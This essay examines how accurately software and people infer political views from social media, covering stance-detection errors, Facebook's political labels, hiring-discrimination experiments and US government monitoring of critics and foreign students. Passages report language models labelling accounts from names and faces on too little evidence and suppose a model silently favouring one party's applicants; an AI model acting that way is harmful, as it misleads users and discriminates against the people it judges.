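Models mislabel some kinds of writing, and some kinds of people, far more often than others, but the arithmetic treats mistakes as random across people.

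Irony is an obvious case. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, built an index of how hard it is to work out a stance from a text. It has seven parts, each scored from 0 to 4:

- whether the text names the target
- whether it is mainly about the target
- how indirectly it expresses the stance
- how much background knowledge it requires
- how much it depends on a missing conversation
- how ambiguous the right label is
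- whether its tone clashes with its meaning

The formula is

SICI = 0.65 × (average score ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (highest score ÷ 4)

The index includes its second half because one severe obstacle can be enough to stop a reader from working out the writer's stance. Suppose Ruth writes, "Lovely, another bike lane. Just what my truck needed," and a model has to infer her stance on the mayor, whom she doesn't mention. Scoring this example 4, 2, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 4 would give an index of about 0.79.

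Niu and Zhang applied the index to two public collections of short texts, including the benchmark that Aldayel and Magdy used. Among texts that expressed a stance, the models' accuracy was 75.5% when the index was below 0.45, 60.5% when it was between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32.3% when it was higher. A language model assigned the index scores, and two others largely agreed with it on a sample of 200, but no human raters checked them.

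On fairly plain texts, models tended to see opposition that wasn't there. On the hardest texts, they tended to answer "none", as they did for 68 of the 87 hardest tweets that opposed their target. Someone using such a model to find a policy's critics would therefore flag some people who had only mentioned the policy and miss the sarcastic critics.

GPT-4o wrongly inferred opposition less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but it failed to infer a stance from the hard texts even more often. Niu and Zhang also tried 15 ways of helping a model with the hardest tweets, such as letting it consult Wikipedia or having several copies debate, but none beat the plain prompt. They suspect that the model often lacks the conversation around a post or information about its author, which extra reasoning can't supply. Quotation causes similar trouble, because someone who posts a slogan to mock it may use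 the same words as someone who supports it.

Another kind of mistake is to label someone on too little evidence, such as three posts. A careful system would decline, but language models often answer anyway. Alizadeh and colleagues had set up 48 dummy accounts for a separate experiment, and X (formerly Twitter) suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. Every model still labeled the suspended accounts, and was about as accurate on their politics as for the live ones. The comparison is rough with so few accounts, but it suggests that the models partly based their answers on names and faces.

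People from lower-income backgrounds are more likely to have accounts with little data. A study of consumer-profiling companies, listed by Northeastern University among its affiliates' research, found that they leave a narrower digital footprint. Differences in the companies' methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so choosing a better vendor might not help much.

People also change their minds, and the signs of a view change too. Ram and colleagues give the example of mentioning the account of Mitt Romney, the Republican politician, which was a sign of right-wing views in 2012. The American right has shifted since Donald Trump's election, so a classifier that still used the 2012 rule would mislabel people whose own opinions had stayed the same. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (2025) is a research agenda for predicting the stance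 of people instead of posts. In it, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues note that researchers lack datasets that record the same users' stances at regular intervals. Without those, nobody can say how quickly a label goes out of date.

Accuracy also varies by language. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a review in which only 15% of the studies or datasets were in languages other than English. Becker and colleagues asked models to rate the tone of stances in five languages on nine-point scales, and every large language model they tested made its biggest errors in Swahili. Some of that error may come from the ratings used for comparison, because the Swahili raters also disagreed with one another more than any others did. Six of the seven models made smaller errors in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. The texts came from different sources and covered different subjects, so the comparison between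 languages is loose, but it does show that an accuracy figure from American English is a poor guide to a dialect or country that nobody has tested.

The last source of error is that people don't always post what they think, so a model can classify the views in their posts correctly and still be wrong about their private views. Bhattacharya and colleagues distinguish a stance, which a person generally expresses in public, from an attitude, which is a private evaluation. The two are related, but people often adjust what they post to suit an audience. In a survey for *Silence and Noise* (2026), participants reported differences between their private beliefs and what they said on social media, and on average felt some pull to conform. About 29% said they instead exaggerated their true opinions.

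*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey answers of 1,129 people on four subjects with the stance their Twitter data seemed to express. The participants had answered a long-running opinion survey and given their Twitter usernames. Recall was high, so the labels identified most supporters and opponents. Precision varied, and in some cases many of the people labelled as supporters or opponents had answered the survey differently. The researchers attribute the mismatches to changes over time, mistakes by both annotators and survey respondents, and the possibility that tweets and survey questions measure different things.

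### What Facebook users said about their labels

All these tests took place in laboratories. The best-known check on a working system came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In September 2018, Hitlin and Rainie (2019, *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 963 adult Facebook users and directed them to the "ad preferences" page, where Facebook listed the categories it had assigned to them. About three quarters had not known the list existed.

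Facebook had given 51% of the users surveyed a political label, split fairly evenly among liberal, conservative and moderate. Of the users with a label, 73% called it very or somewhat accurate and 27% called it not very or not at all accurate. The second group was about one in seven of all the users surveyed.

Among people with a label, 36% of self-described moderates said it described them badly, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. Kitchener and colleagues also had trouble classifying centrists. Systems that offer only two labels, or that sort people into clusters, have no category for them.

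The 27% measures whether people felt that a label suited them, so it is an error rate only in a loose sense. Some people may have called a label "somewhat accurate" out of politeness. Facebook's categories also drew partly on information users had supplied, so some labels may have involved little guesswork. Facebook had left about half of its users without a political label, possibly because it knew too little about them. A system that had to label everybody would probably have done worse.

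Later checks on working systems have mostly tested other labels. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested over 90 ready-made audiences, defined by demographics and interests, from 19 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. They found that the audiences varied greatly in accuracy. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), advertising platforms still don't publish estimates of how accurate their data are, and outside audits have reached conflicting results.

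There is even less evidence about how accurate political labels are. Bekavac and Mayer note that the code X has published does not include the accuracy of Grok's political tags. They also found that the code can count how many left, right and neutral posts each user sees, though this count is off by default.

### Checking the flags by hand

Defenders of profiling can reasonably reply that the software only ranks people and a human makes the decision. In the example with a million accounts, a flagged person is about eight times as likely to hold the view as someone picked at random, so flagging saves the reviewer effort.

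But the list still has 108,000 names. Du and colleagues allow a human profiler one hour per person. At that rate, one reviewer would need about 54 working years to check everyone. An agency would either rush the checks or check only the highest-ranked people.

Looking only at the flags a model is most confident about works if its confidence tracks its accuracy. It did for the partisans Lee and colleagues studied, but Niu and Zhang found that models were often confident and wrong about texts of middling difficulty, so a wrong flag can rank high. They suggest sending the difficult texts to a person and leaving the easy ones to the software, but this requires measuring difficulty separately from the model's confidence.

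Reviewers can also be wrong, and they usually work from the same posts as the machine. The human readers in the study by Lee and colleagues were right about 85% of the time when judging partisans. A reviewer who did equally well on the list of 108,000 would confirm 7,650 of the 9,000 real holders and, by mistake, 14,850 of the 99,000 others. The precision after this review would be 34%.

Even that assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the software misclassifies a sarcastic post, the reviewer may well misread it too. Joseph and colleagues found that human readings of people's tweets also failed to match those people's survey answers.

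The flag itself may also influence a reviewer. The readers for Cohen and Ruths and for Lee and colleagues judged without seeing a machine's verdict, but a reviewer who opens a file marked "opponent, 92%" may just look for the post that confirms it. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion automation bias. These studies didn't measure how strong this bias is with labels for people's views, so the 34% could be optimistic for this reason too.

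Human review helps most when the reviewer has information the software lacked. Ruth or her pastor could correct her label in a minute. Asking Ruth is easy, but it would reveal to her that somebody had been profiling her, which a secretive profiler will want to avoid.

### When a more accurate label does more harm

Inaccuracy is nearly the whole problem for people with false labels. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a marketer named Lowcock whom data brokers have profiled as a heavy drinker and smoker who takes part in extreme sports. None of this is true. Lowcock worries that such mistakes could affect insurance premiums or access to services, a worry that a more accurate model would remove.

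Better accuracy would not help a person whose label is right. Experts told The Record that correct inferences can be equally damaging. In the example of the million accounts, improving the accuracy on non-holders from 90% to 99.9% spares about 98,000 people a false flag, but the 9,000 real holders stay on the list and are worse off. When eleven names in twelve are wrong, a person who denies the label is probably telling the truth, and an official who wants to punish holders will waste most of the effort. Once 90% of the names are right, few people will believe a denial, and punishing everyone on the list becomes practical. Raising recall from 90% to 99% would expose another 900 holders.

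How accurate a profiler needs to be depends on who is harmed by its mistakes. An advertiser can make money from a list with 8.3% precision, because wasted adverts are cheap and the list still contains a far higher share of the target audience than a random sample would. If a government questions everyone on the same list, nearly all the harm from its errors falls on the 99,000 people wrongly included, so the government may see no reason to buy a better classifier. If it does buy one, the dissidents it is looking for become easier to identify, because fewer people are wrongly listed alongside them.

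## Discrimination by employers, landlords and companies

Even an inaccurate label can be useful to an employer. When 200 people apply for one job, the recruiter mostly needs reasons to shorten the list, and rejecting a good applicant by mistake does the firm little harm if other good ones remain. Nearly all of the harm falls on the applicant, who seldom learns the reason for the rejection.

### How a label becomes a refusal

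Suppose Ruth applies for an office job at a private school. To learn more than is on her application form, the recruiter looks her up or pays a screening firm for a background check that covers social media. The search may turn up the account of another woman with the same name. A person or a model then reads the account and produces a score, a flag such as "political content", or just a bad impression. When the recruiter ranks the applicants, Ruth falls below the cutoff and gets the same polite rejection email as the other unsuccessful applicants.

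At the price Du and colleagues reported, an employer could profile 200 applicants for $118, and a landlord could profile 30 prospective tenants for about $18.

Mistakes often go uncorrected. Ruth can't dispute a label she has never seen, and the recruiter never finds out how well she would have done the job. A recruiter who believes that Democrats make bad colleagues, and so rejects them, can therefore go on believing it for an entire career. Whether rejecting Ruth is legal depends on the country and on who ran the check.

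### Refusals that never mention politics

In the simplest case, the recruiter sees "Democrat" beside Ruth's name and deliberately rejects her because of it. But a firm can also exclude one party's supporters without anyone there thinking about politics, if it screens for a trait that tends to go with party support.

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 applicants, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. It screens them with a model trained on its past hiring decisions. The model has learned to reject people who follow forums about electric cars, because the manager who made those decisions hated them. If 30% of the Democrats and 10% of the Republicans follow such forums, the model rejects 150 Democrats and 50 Republicans, even though the firm has no record of anyone's party.

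The firm couldn't fix this by deleting applicants' party from the data, because the data doesn't list it. The usual test for discrimination, in which researchers send in applications that are identical except for the party, wouldn't detect the problem either, because the model would treat those applications alike. An auditor would have to compare the rejection rates of Democrats and Republicans, which requires knowing each applicant's party. The firm would have to ask people for their party or estimate it with the same kind of profiling that raised the concern.

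Most of the experiments below change one detail about an applicant and keep everything else the same. They show how people act once they know that detail, but they would not detect the electric-car rule.

### What employers do with a stated party

Polarization Research Lab's *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* summarises an experiment that Karen Gift and Thomas Gift ran around the time of the 2012 American presidential election. They sent 1,200 résumés to 400 job adverts in one very conservative county (Collin, in Texas) and one very liberal one (Alameda, in California). Each employer got three, all for fictional recent graduates with similar skills and experience. One applicant had worked on Barack Obama's campaign, one on John McCain's, and one for a trade organisation with no party ties. The researchers then counted call-backs, meaning interview offers and other positive replies.

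| Résumé | Call-backs, conservative county | Call-backs, liberal county |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| No party | 17.1% | 9.6% |
| Democrat | 14.1% | 10.1% |

In the conservative county, a Democrat had to send about seven résumés for each call-back and a Republican about five. In the liberal county, a Republican had to send 13 and a Democrat about 10.

When Gift and Gift pooled the two counties, applicants from the local minority party did significantly worse than applicants who named no party, while applicants from the majority party did not do significantly better. Job seekers therefore had little to gain and something to lose by naming a party, so it was sensible not to mention one. Leaving it out doesn't protect them if the employer can estimate their party anyway.

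The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The study covered only two fairly urban counties, and every applicant was a college-educated man with a name that most Americans would take for white. The researchers also used a one-tailed significance test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. They had to use a county's vote as a stand-in for the politics of whoever read the résumé. They suggested that later studies could estimate the parties of individual hiring managers from their Twitter accounts.

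For *Political discrimination in hiring*, a larger study in Sweden, Sinclair and Granberg (2026) submitted 11,461 fictitious job applications after the 2022 general election. They found that listing a political affiliation cut the chance of a positive reply by about 2 percentage points. Employers penalized applicants for listing parties of the left or the right, but on the right the penalty came from the Sweden Democrats, a populist party, and varied with how the local area voted. The penalty appeared in cities but not in rural municipalities. For Arab men, naming a party raised the chance of a positive reply.

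The Swedish pattern looks less like partisan loyalty than the American one does. If employers mark down left-wing and right-wing applicants alike, many of them may simply dislike seeing politics on a job application. Some will also expect an applicant who names a party on a CV to argue about politics at work. Ruth has not named a party on hers, so the 2 points may be too high or too low for people like her, whose views an employer has inferred.

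### Information the applicant never sent

Two other experiments come closer to Ruth's situation, because employers had to look online to find the revealing detail. For *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* (2020), Acquisti and Fong created social network profiles for invented candidates and applied for jobs on their behalf with more than 4,000 American employers. They compared a Muslim candidate with a Christian one, and a gay candidate with a straight one.

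Acquisti and Fong found evidence that employers searched for the candidates online. Nationally, they found no significant difference in call-backs in either comparison, but in Republican areas employers were biased against the Muslim candidate. An online experiment also found more bias among participants who were more likely to report a conservative party affiliation. In a 2013 version of the paper, they warned against concluding that conservative politics caused the bias, because people aren't randomly assigned to parties or places, and the areas may differ in other ways.

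The national result is weaker reassurance than it seems, because an employer who never looks can't discriminate on what is online. Roughly,

gap in call-backs = share of employers who look × gap among those who look

If a fifth of employers look candidates up online, and those employers call the Muslim candidate back 10 percentage points less often, the gap across all employers is only 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the callback rate from 12% to 10%, researchers would need nearly 4,000 applications for each candidate. Acquisti and Fong's experiment had a little over 4,000 employers for all four candidates, so it could have missed quite severe discrimination by a minority of employers.

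For *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?* (2014), Manant, Pajak and Soulié sent more than 800 job applications over 12 months from two fictitious people who differed in their apparent origins, which only their Facebook profiles revealed. The call-back rates differed by 37%, and the applicant who seemed to be of foreign origin got fewer calls. Results on origin, religion and sexual orientation are not estimates of discrimination over political opinions, such as against Democrats, but they do show that some recruiters look applicants up and act on what they find.

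### Why people mark down the other side

Field experiments show that employers discriminate but not why. To find out why, Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024, *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*) recruited 543 Republicans and 545 Democrats online to act as employers, and gave each of them 100 cents in each of 30 hiring rounds.

In each round, the participant saw a short profile of a worker (gender, race, age group, education and party) and stated the highest wage they would pay. A computer then drew a random market wage for one of the rounds. If that wage was lower than the stated maximum, the participant hired the worker, paid the market wage and received the value of the work. Otherwise nothing happened.

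This procedure rewards honesty. Someone who expects a worker to produce 60 cents' worth should offer 60. At 50, they would miss a profitable hire if the market wage were 55, and at 70, they could end up paying 65 for 60 cents' worth of work. A participant who offers less to workers from the other party gives up money, unless those workers really do perform worse.

The workers had transcribed grocery receipts in an earlier experiment, so the researchers knew how well they had done. Participants bid on four aspects of that work: accuracy, willingness to attempt the hard receipts, response to criticism, and doing an optional extra task.

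Participants offered members of the other party 7.5% less than members of their own, a penalty almost 80% as large as the premium they paid for a college degree. They offered independents only 2.5% less, which suggests that hostility to opponents mattered more than favour towards allies. Democrats penalised Republicans 45% more than Republicans penalised Democrats. The penalty was similar for all four aspects of the work.

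To separate the possible motives, Abel and colleagues told half of the participants that the worker would actually receive the wage. If people had wanted to deprive opponents of money, this group should have offered them even less, but the difference was small and not significant. Beliefs about productivity mattered much more. Members of both parties expected the other side to be about 7 percentage points less productive. In fact, the Republican workers did 4 points better than the Democrats, a gap that could be due to chance.

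Wrong beliefs about productivity explained only part of the wage penalty. Participants who thought the two parties equally productive still paid supporters of the other party 3.5% less. The penalty was also larger the more a participant disliked the other party, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about productivity.

About 38% of participants admitted that the worker's politics was an important criterion. They imposed a penalty of 17%, compared with under 3% for everyone else. So most of the discrimination came from people who knowingly discriminated and were willing to say so on a survey.

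The wages were very small and most participants were not hiring managers, though the 56% who had formally taken part in hiring showed a similar penalty of 6.5%. The profiles also gave little information. Real recruiters have references and interviews, and knowing more about a candidate might reduce the influence of party affiliation. The experiment more closely resembles a recruiter's first cut through 200 names.

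Research on real firms suggests that this preference also exists outside the laboratory. Abel and colleagues describe a study of Brazilian workers and company owners by Colonnelli and others (2024), which found that owners tended to employ people from their own party. These employees were more likely to be promoted and earned more, despite being less qualified. In the same study's survey, 86% of owners said that they learned a candidate's politics at some point during hiring, which did not require software. Among Abel and colleagues' participants with hiring experience, 52% were at least somewhat confident that they knew applicants' politics.

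None of these experiments involved landlords, but politics may matter in housing too, even though landlords rarely spend the day with their tenants. Abel and colleagues' participants never met the workers either. A landlord who thinks that people on the other political side are unreliable may worry about the rent for the same reason that an employer worries about the work.

### What changes when software does the looking

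Discrimination of this kind is much older than social media, and half of recruiters may think they can guess an applicant's party without help. Screening software would increase the first term in the formula above, the share of employers who look, because it would process all 200 applicants' timelines when a recruiter wouldn't read them. If all employers had a report on every applicant, a 10-point gap among the fifth who now look could become a 10-point gap overall. That assumes the other employers would behave the same way, but they may be less prejudiced than those who go searching.

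Mistaken labels can narrow the gap between groups while still harming individuals. Suppose the employers in Gift and Gift's conservative county had used a classifier that correctly labeled 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans, and had responded to its labels as they did to the résumés. The call-back rate for Democrats would rise from 14.1% to 15.2%, because the classifier would label some of them Republican. The rate for Republicans would fall from 19.7% to 18.6%. The gap would shrink from 5.6 points to 3.4, which might look like progress in an audit. But the classifier would mislabel 200 of every 1,000 Republican applicants, and about 11 of those would lose a call-back as a result.

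Human prejudice varies between employers, and the disadvantaged applicants in every experiment above still got some call-backs. But if a few hundred employers in a region all buy reports from the same screening firm, they all receive Ruth's mistaken label, and sending more applications helps her less.

Screening firms have a reasonable argument on their side. A recruiter who scrolls through Ruth's account sees her church, her friends and her taste in music, and can't forget them. A separate firm can run the search and pass on only what matters for the job. Acquisti and Fong's results are a reason to want that. How well it works depends on what the firm flags. A flag for "threatened a colleague" leaves Ruth's politics out of the report, but a flag for "political content" or "negative attitude" lets them back in. Language models would probably also apply such loose categories badly, given Niu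 and Zhang's finding that they tend to detect opposition that isn't there.

Employers can also ask a language model to rank applications instead of using a screening firm. Lee and colleagues' models inferred people's political parties from ordinary conversation when asked to. A model told only to pick the best candidate may use the same associations between language and party without mentioning them, and so favour one side's applicants.

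Political discrimination in hiring is easier to test for in a model than in a person. An auditor can submit the same CV thousands of times, changing only the party, and count how often the model shortlists it. The auditor should then remove the party and change only the hobbies, say from deer hunting to a Taylor Swift fan club, because a model could ignore a stated party and still mark down CVs for hobbies associated with it. Developers also replace models often, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

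The records that employers might use to train a screening model are themselves biased. A model trained on the promotions at the Brazilian firms would learn to favor applicants with traits common among the owners' fellow partisans, and its scores would look like forecasts of who does well.

### Threats, abuse and opinions

Employers and companies can have good reasons to care about what people write. A school should not hire somebody who has threatened its pupils, and a firm should give its staff some protection from a colleague who sends them abusive messages.

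Ignoring a warning can have terrible consequences. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user. Company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and banned the account. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, including five children at a school.

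Reporting someone can also go wrong. Anthropic, another AI company, told the San Francisco police about a man who had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking, as Daniel Boguslaw recounts in *The American Prospect* (2026). Anthropic declined to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. The company may well have been right to report him, but the police had to rely on its reading of the messages.

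Both companies were reacting to something a particular person had done: they had written a post, and other people could read it and disagree about what it meant. A label such as "likely extremist, 87%" means only that a person resembles other people. Ruth could not answer it even if she saw it, because it doesn't identify any act for her to deny or explain. The same is true of a flag shown without the post that triggered it.

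Very few applicants would ever attack a colleague, so if a classifier predicted violence from opinions, nearly everyone it flagged would be harmless. They would lose a job because their posts resembled an attacker's. A recruiter who looked only for actual threats would still make mistakes, but each would be about a message someone had sent.

A recruiter can check whether a hiring rule targets threats or political views by imagining the same post from the other political camp. The rule concerns threats if the recruiter would reject both a Republican and a Democrat for telling a councillor "I know where you live". If the recruiter would excuse one of them as a hothead, the rule concerns politics, regardless of how the policy is worded.

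For some jobs, it is hard to say when rejecting applicants for their attitudes is discrimination. A political campaign can reasonably refuse to employ supporters of its opponent, and a clinic that gives vaccinations needs nurses who will give them. The campaign can state its requirement in the job advert, and the clinic can ask applicants whether they will do the work. A nurse who privately doubts a vaccine but agrees to give it meets the clinic's requirement. A classifier that searched her social media account for doubts could still reject her, along with applicants who had shared an article only to argue against it.

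## Governments acting on people's online views

A government that dislikes Ruth's apparent politics can open a file on her, send agents to speak to her or, if she is a foreigner, deport her. The best-documented cases come from the United States, where lawsuits have forced officials to explain under oath how they chose people. In those cases, analysts and officials did nearly all the choosing by hand. Software has a larger part in other American programmes, but the public knows much less about how those work.

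### Counting criticism of ICE

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arrests and deports people who have no right to be in the country. On 1 December 2026, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation into ICE's plans to monitor social media. The documents they found include a 36-page plan from May 2025 that allows contractors to "monitor and analyze all social media activities" in real time, according to MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026).

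*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes ICE's plan to monitor Facebook, X, Instagram, Reddit and several other platforms. Contractors track mentions of ICE and class each post as positive, neutral or negative towards the agency. They may also run facial recognition, locate users, search for deleted posts and write psychological profiles. They must send ICE daily, weekly, monthly and yearly reports, even when they have no activity to report. The daily reports should summarise "negative references to ICE", according to *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026).

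ICE says it wants to find threats to its staff. An earlier notice to contractors, which Common Dreams quotes, gives the purpose as "to protect ICE senior leaders, personnel, and facilities". Police and other agencies receive threats online, and few people would object to an agency reading them.

Sorting posts into positive, neutral and negative towards ICE is stance detection with ICE as the target, and it doesn't measure threat. Suppose Ruth writes, "ICE came to our church's food bank on Tuesday and half the volunteers were in tears." That would probably go into the daily report as a negative reference, though it threatens nobody. A post that gives an agent's home address without comment is neutral, but it puts the agent in far more danger. Genuine threats are rare, so most of the critics found in such a search would be harmless, even though ICE could argue that critics are a sensible place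 to look because its admirers rarely make threats. Niu and Zhang found that models tend to label plain texts as opposed when they contain no opposition, which suggests that some of the people found wouldn't even be critics.

The Intercept, an investigative news site, found that ICE also wants contractors to judge whether a person has a "proclivity for violence". The signs include "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". ICE explains the method only by referring to "social and behavioral sciences" and "psychological profiles", so nobody outside the agency can check how much of the judgement comes from software, or how often it is wrong.

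Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the *Monitor* that ICE seems to be using the threats as a pretext to pursue people who say things it doesn't like. His remark appears in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*.

In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator, at a polling site in New York where she was working. Gonyea had published a post identifying Jonathan Ross, the agent who fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. According to Maxwell, the agents gave her a written warning and asked her to delete the post and sign the notice. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published Ross's home address. She denies this and has filed a records request for the evidence. Whether the warning concerned a danger to Ross or criticism of ICE depends on which account is true. It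 is unclear whether ICE learned of the post through software, a contractor or a complaint from the public.

Gonyea knows that ICE read her post, but DHS said in an August 2025 privacy assessment that it will not notify the people whose information the programme collects.

ICE has a separate plan to search social media for people to arrest. Bennett, in *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy*, describes a request to companies that could do this around the clock. The posts would go into ICE's main investigative database, which the data company Palantir built. That database already uses algorithms to filter large populations and produce leads, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down*. The planning documents bar contractors from creating fake profiles, interacting with people online or keeping personal data on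 their own networks, but these rules don't stop ICE from acting on a mistaken lead.

### "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. Officials wanted to cancel the visas of any who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel in October 2023. They called the effort "Catch and Revoke".

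Axios did not report which model the department would use, what instructions it would get or how often it made mistakes. Hamas supporters are probably a small minority of foreign students, so even an accurate classifier could flag mostly students who don't support Hamas.

The labels a classifier gives people would depend as much on its instructions as on the model. At a trial in July 2025, John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified that calling for an arms embargo on Israel could count as support for a terrorist organisation under immigration law. Asked about a call to limit military aid, he answered, "In my opinion, yes." Some US senators have voted to block arms sales to Israel. A classifier that followed Armstrong's reading perfectly would be 100% accurate when measured against that reading, yet it would give the same label to a supporter of Hamas and to a student who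 agreed with those senators.

Much of the screening of visa applicants was manual. The American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), a court filing by opponents of the policy, lists a "Catch and Revoke" cable and later cables on enhanced and expanded screening. In June 2025, the State Department told student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public so that consular officers could read them.

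### From a list of names to an arrest

Armstrong was testifying in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit over the arrest of foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published a summary of the testimony that quotes the officials directly. The institute helped to bring the lawsuit, so its summary comes from one side of the case.

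Peter Hatch, a senior ICE official, testified that in early 2025 the agency set up a "Tiger Team" to investigate student protesters. The team worked through about 5,000 names, relying mainly on lists from Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website whose anonymous operators manually compile and publish profiles of students and academics they consider hostile to Israel. The site listed people for organising protest camps, signing letters or writing opinion articles, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*.

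| Step | Who took it | Software or people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing names | Mostly Canary Mission | People | About 5,000 names |
| Writing reports | About 10 ICE analysts | People | 100 to 200 reports |
| Referring cases to the State Department | Andre Watson, a senior ICE official | People | Watson referred every case he received |
| Recommending action | Armstrong and colleagues | People | Memos to senior officials |
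| Ordering deportation | Rubio, in the best-known cases | People | Arrests, then court cases |

The analysts narrowed the list, writing reports on only 2% to 4% of the names. But Watson, who reviewed cases after that, admitted under questioning that he had referred every case that reached him under the programme, so his review removed no false flags.

Agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University activist, one day after Watson's office referred him. Rubio approved the memo on deporting Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia student, one day after the office referred him.

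ICE arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a student at Tufts University, after she had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. In its memo on her, the State Department noted that ICE had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organisation, but it still recommended deportation. A more accurate classifier would not have helped Öztürk, because her case did not depend on a mistaken reading of her views.

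A shortage of analysts limited how many protesters ICE could investigate in 2025. Software would largely remove that limit, and could have made the programme much larger. Hatch testified that the agency needed a special team because a normal unit "couldn't handle that workload". Du and colleagues allow a human profiler one hour per person, so ten analysts would need more than 12 weeks of full-time work to profile 5,000 people. At the speed and price that Du and colleagues measured for AutoProfiler, one copy would profile all 5,000 in under two days for about $3,000.

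### Federal judges against the policy

Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025, after a trial in Boston without a jury. In the *Deportation Ruling* (2025), he found that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian protest, and that they had meant to frighten others into silence. The government had denied at trial that the policy existed. Young held that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it punished people for taking one side of an argument.

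At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Young accused cabinet secretaries of a "breathtaking" conspiracy against free speech but declined to issue a broad injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for 'Breathtaking' Free Speech Plot* (2026). His 22 January order declared the policy unconstitutional and gave particular protection to noncitizen members of the academic groups that had sued. The case is now before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, where the government filed its latest brief on 29 October 2026.

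A second federal judge, Noël Wise, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. Wise wrote, "In the United States, freedom of speech belongs to the people" (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

Both rulings concerned deportation, but a lawsuit in New York challenges the monitoring itself. Three labour unions are suing the State Department and DHS over what they call surveillance of people's online speech based on its viewpoint. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that supports the suit. He has not decided whether the surveillance is lawful, but the unions can now seek evidence from the government and may learn which tools the agencies use and what those tools search for.

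### The ruling on Mahdawi

Mahdawi lost his case before the Board of Immigration Appeals on 4 December 2026. He grew up in a refugee camp in the Palestinian territories and has been a lawful permanent resident of the United States for more than a decade. The Board is part of the Justice Department, so its judges work for the administration that wants to deport him.

The government relies on a law that makes a noncitizen deportable if the Secretary of State has "reasonable ground to believe" that the person's presence or activities could have serious consequences for foreign policy. The test is a prediction about foreign relations, so Mahdawi can't defeat the government's case by showing that officials misread his opinions.

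An immigration judge ended Mahdawi's case in February, ruling that the government had not properly authenticated Rubio's memo. The Board of Immigration Appeals overturned that decision in April, and in June the judge ordered Mahdawi's removal to Jordan. The Board then rejected his constitutional arguments in *Matter of M-K-M-* (2026), partly overruling its earlier decisions that it could not judge whether a law is constitutional.

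Reason's *Non-Citizens May Be Deported for Speech That Would Be Constitutionally Protected* (2026) reproduces the Board's reasoning, which is also the best statement of the government's case. In 1904 the Supreme Court allowed the government to exclude foreign anarchists, and in 1952 and 1954 it allowed the deportation of Communist Party members. Deportation is legally a civil matter, not a punishment, so rules against punishing speech do not automatically apply. Noncitizens stay by permission, which Congress may withdraw. The Board concluded that Mahdawi cannot use whatever free-speech rights he has to block the immigration laws.

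These precedents make the government's position stronger than it might seem from the two district court rulings, but they don't settle the matter. In 1945 the Supreme Court said that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech, a statement the Board reads narrowly. The Communist cases depended on party membership, while the government objects to Mahdawi's part in protests. The Board also relies on a 1999 ruling, but the passage it quotes is about people in the country unlawfully, and Mahdawi is there legally.

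Mohsen Mahdawi's lawyer David Cole adds in ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026) that silencing foreigners also deprives citizens of the chance to hear from their neighbours and classmates. Mahdawi has taken his case to the First Circuit, and the government can't deport him while it is pending. The First Circuit will also consider the government's appeal in *AAUP v. Rubio*. Mahmoud Khalil, whom the Board has also found deportable, has a case before the Fifth Circuit, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to End Mahmoud Khalil’s Deportation Proceedings* explains. If the two courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

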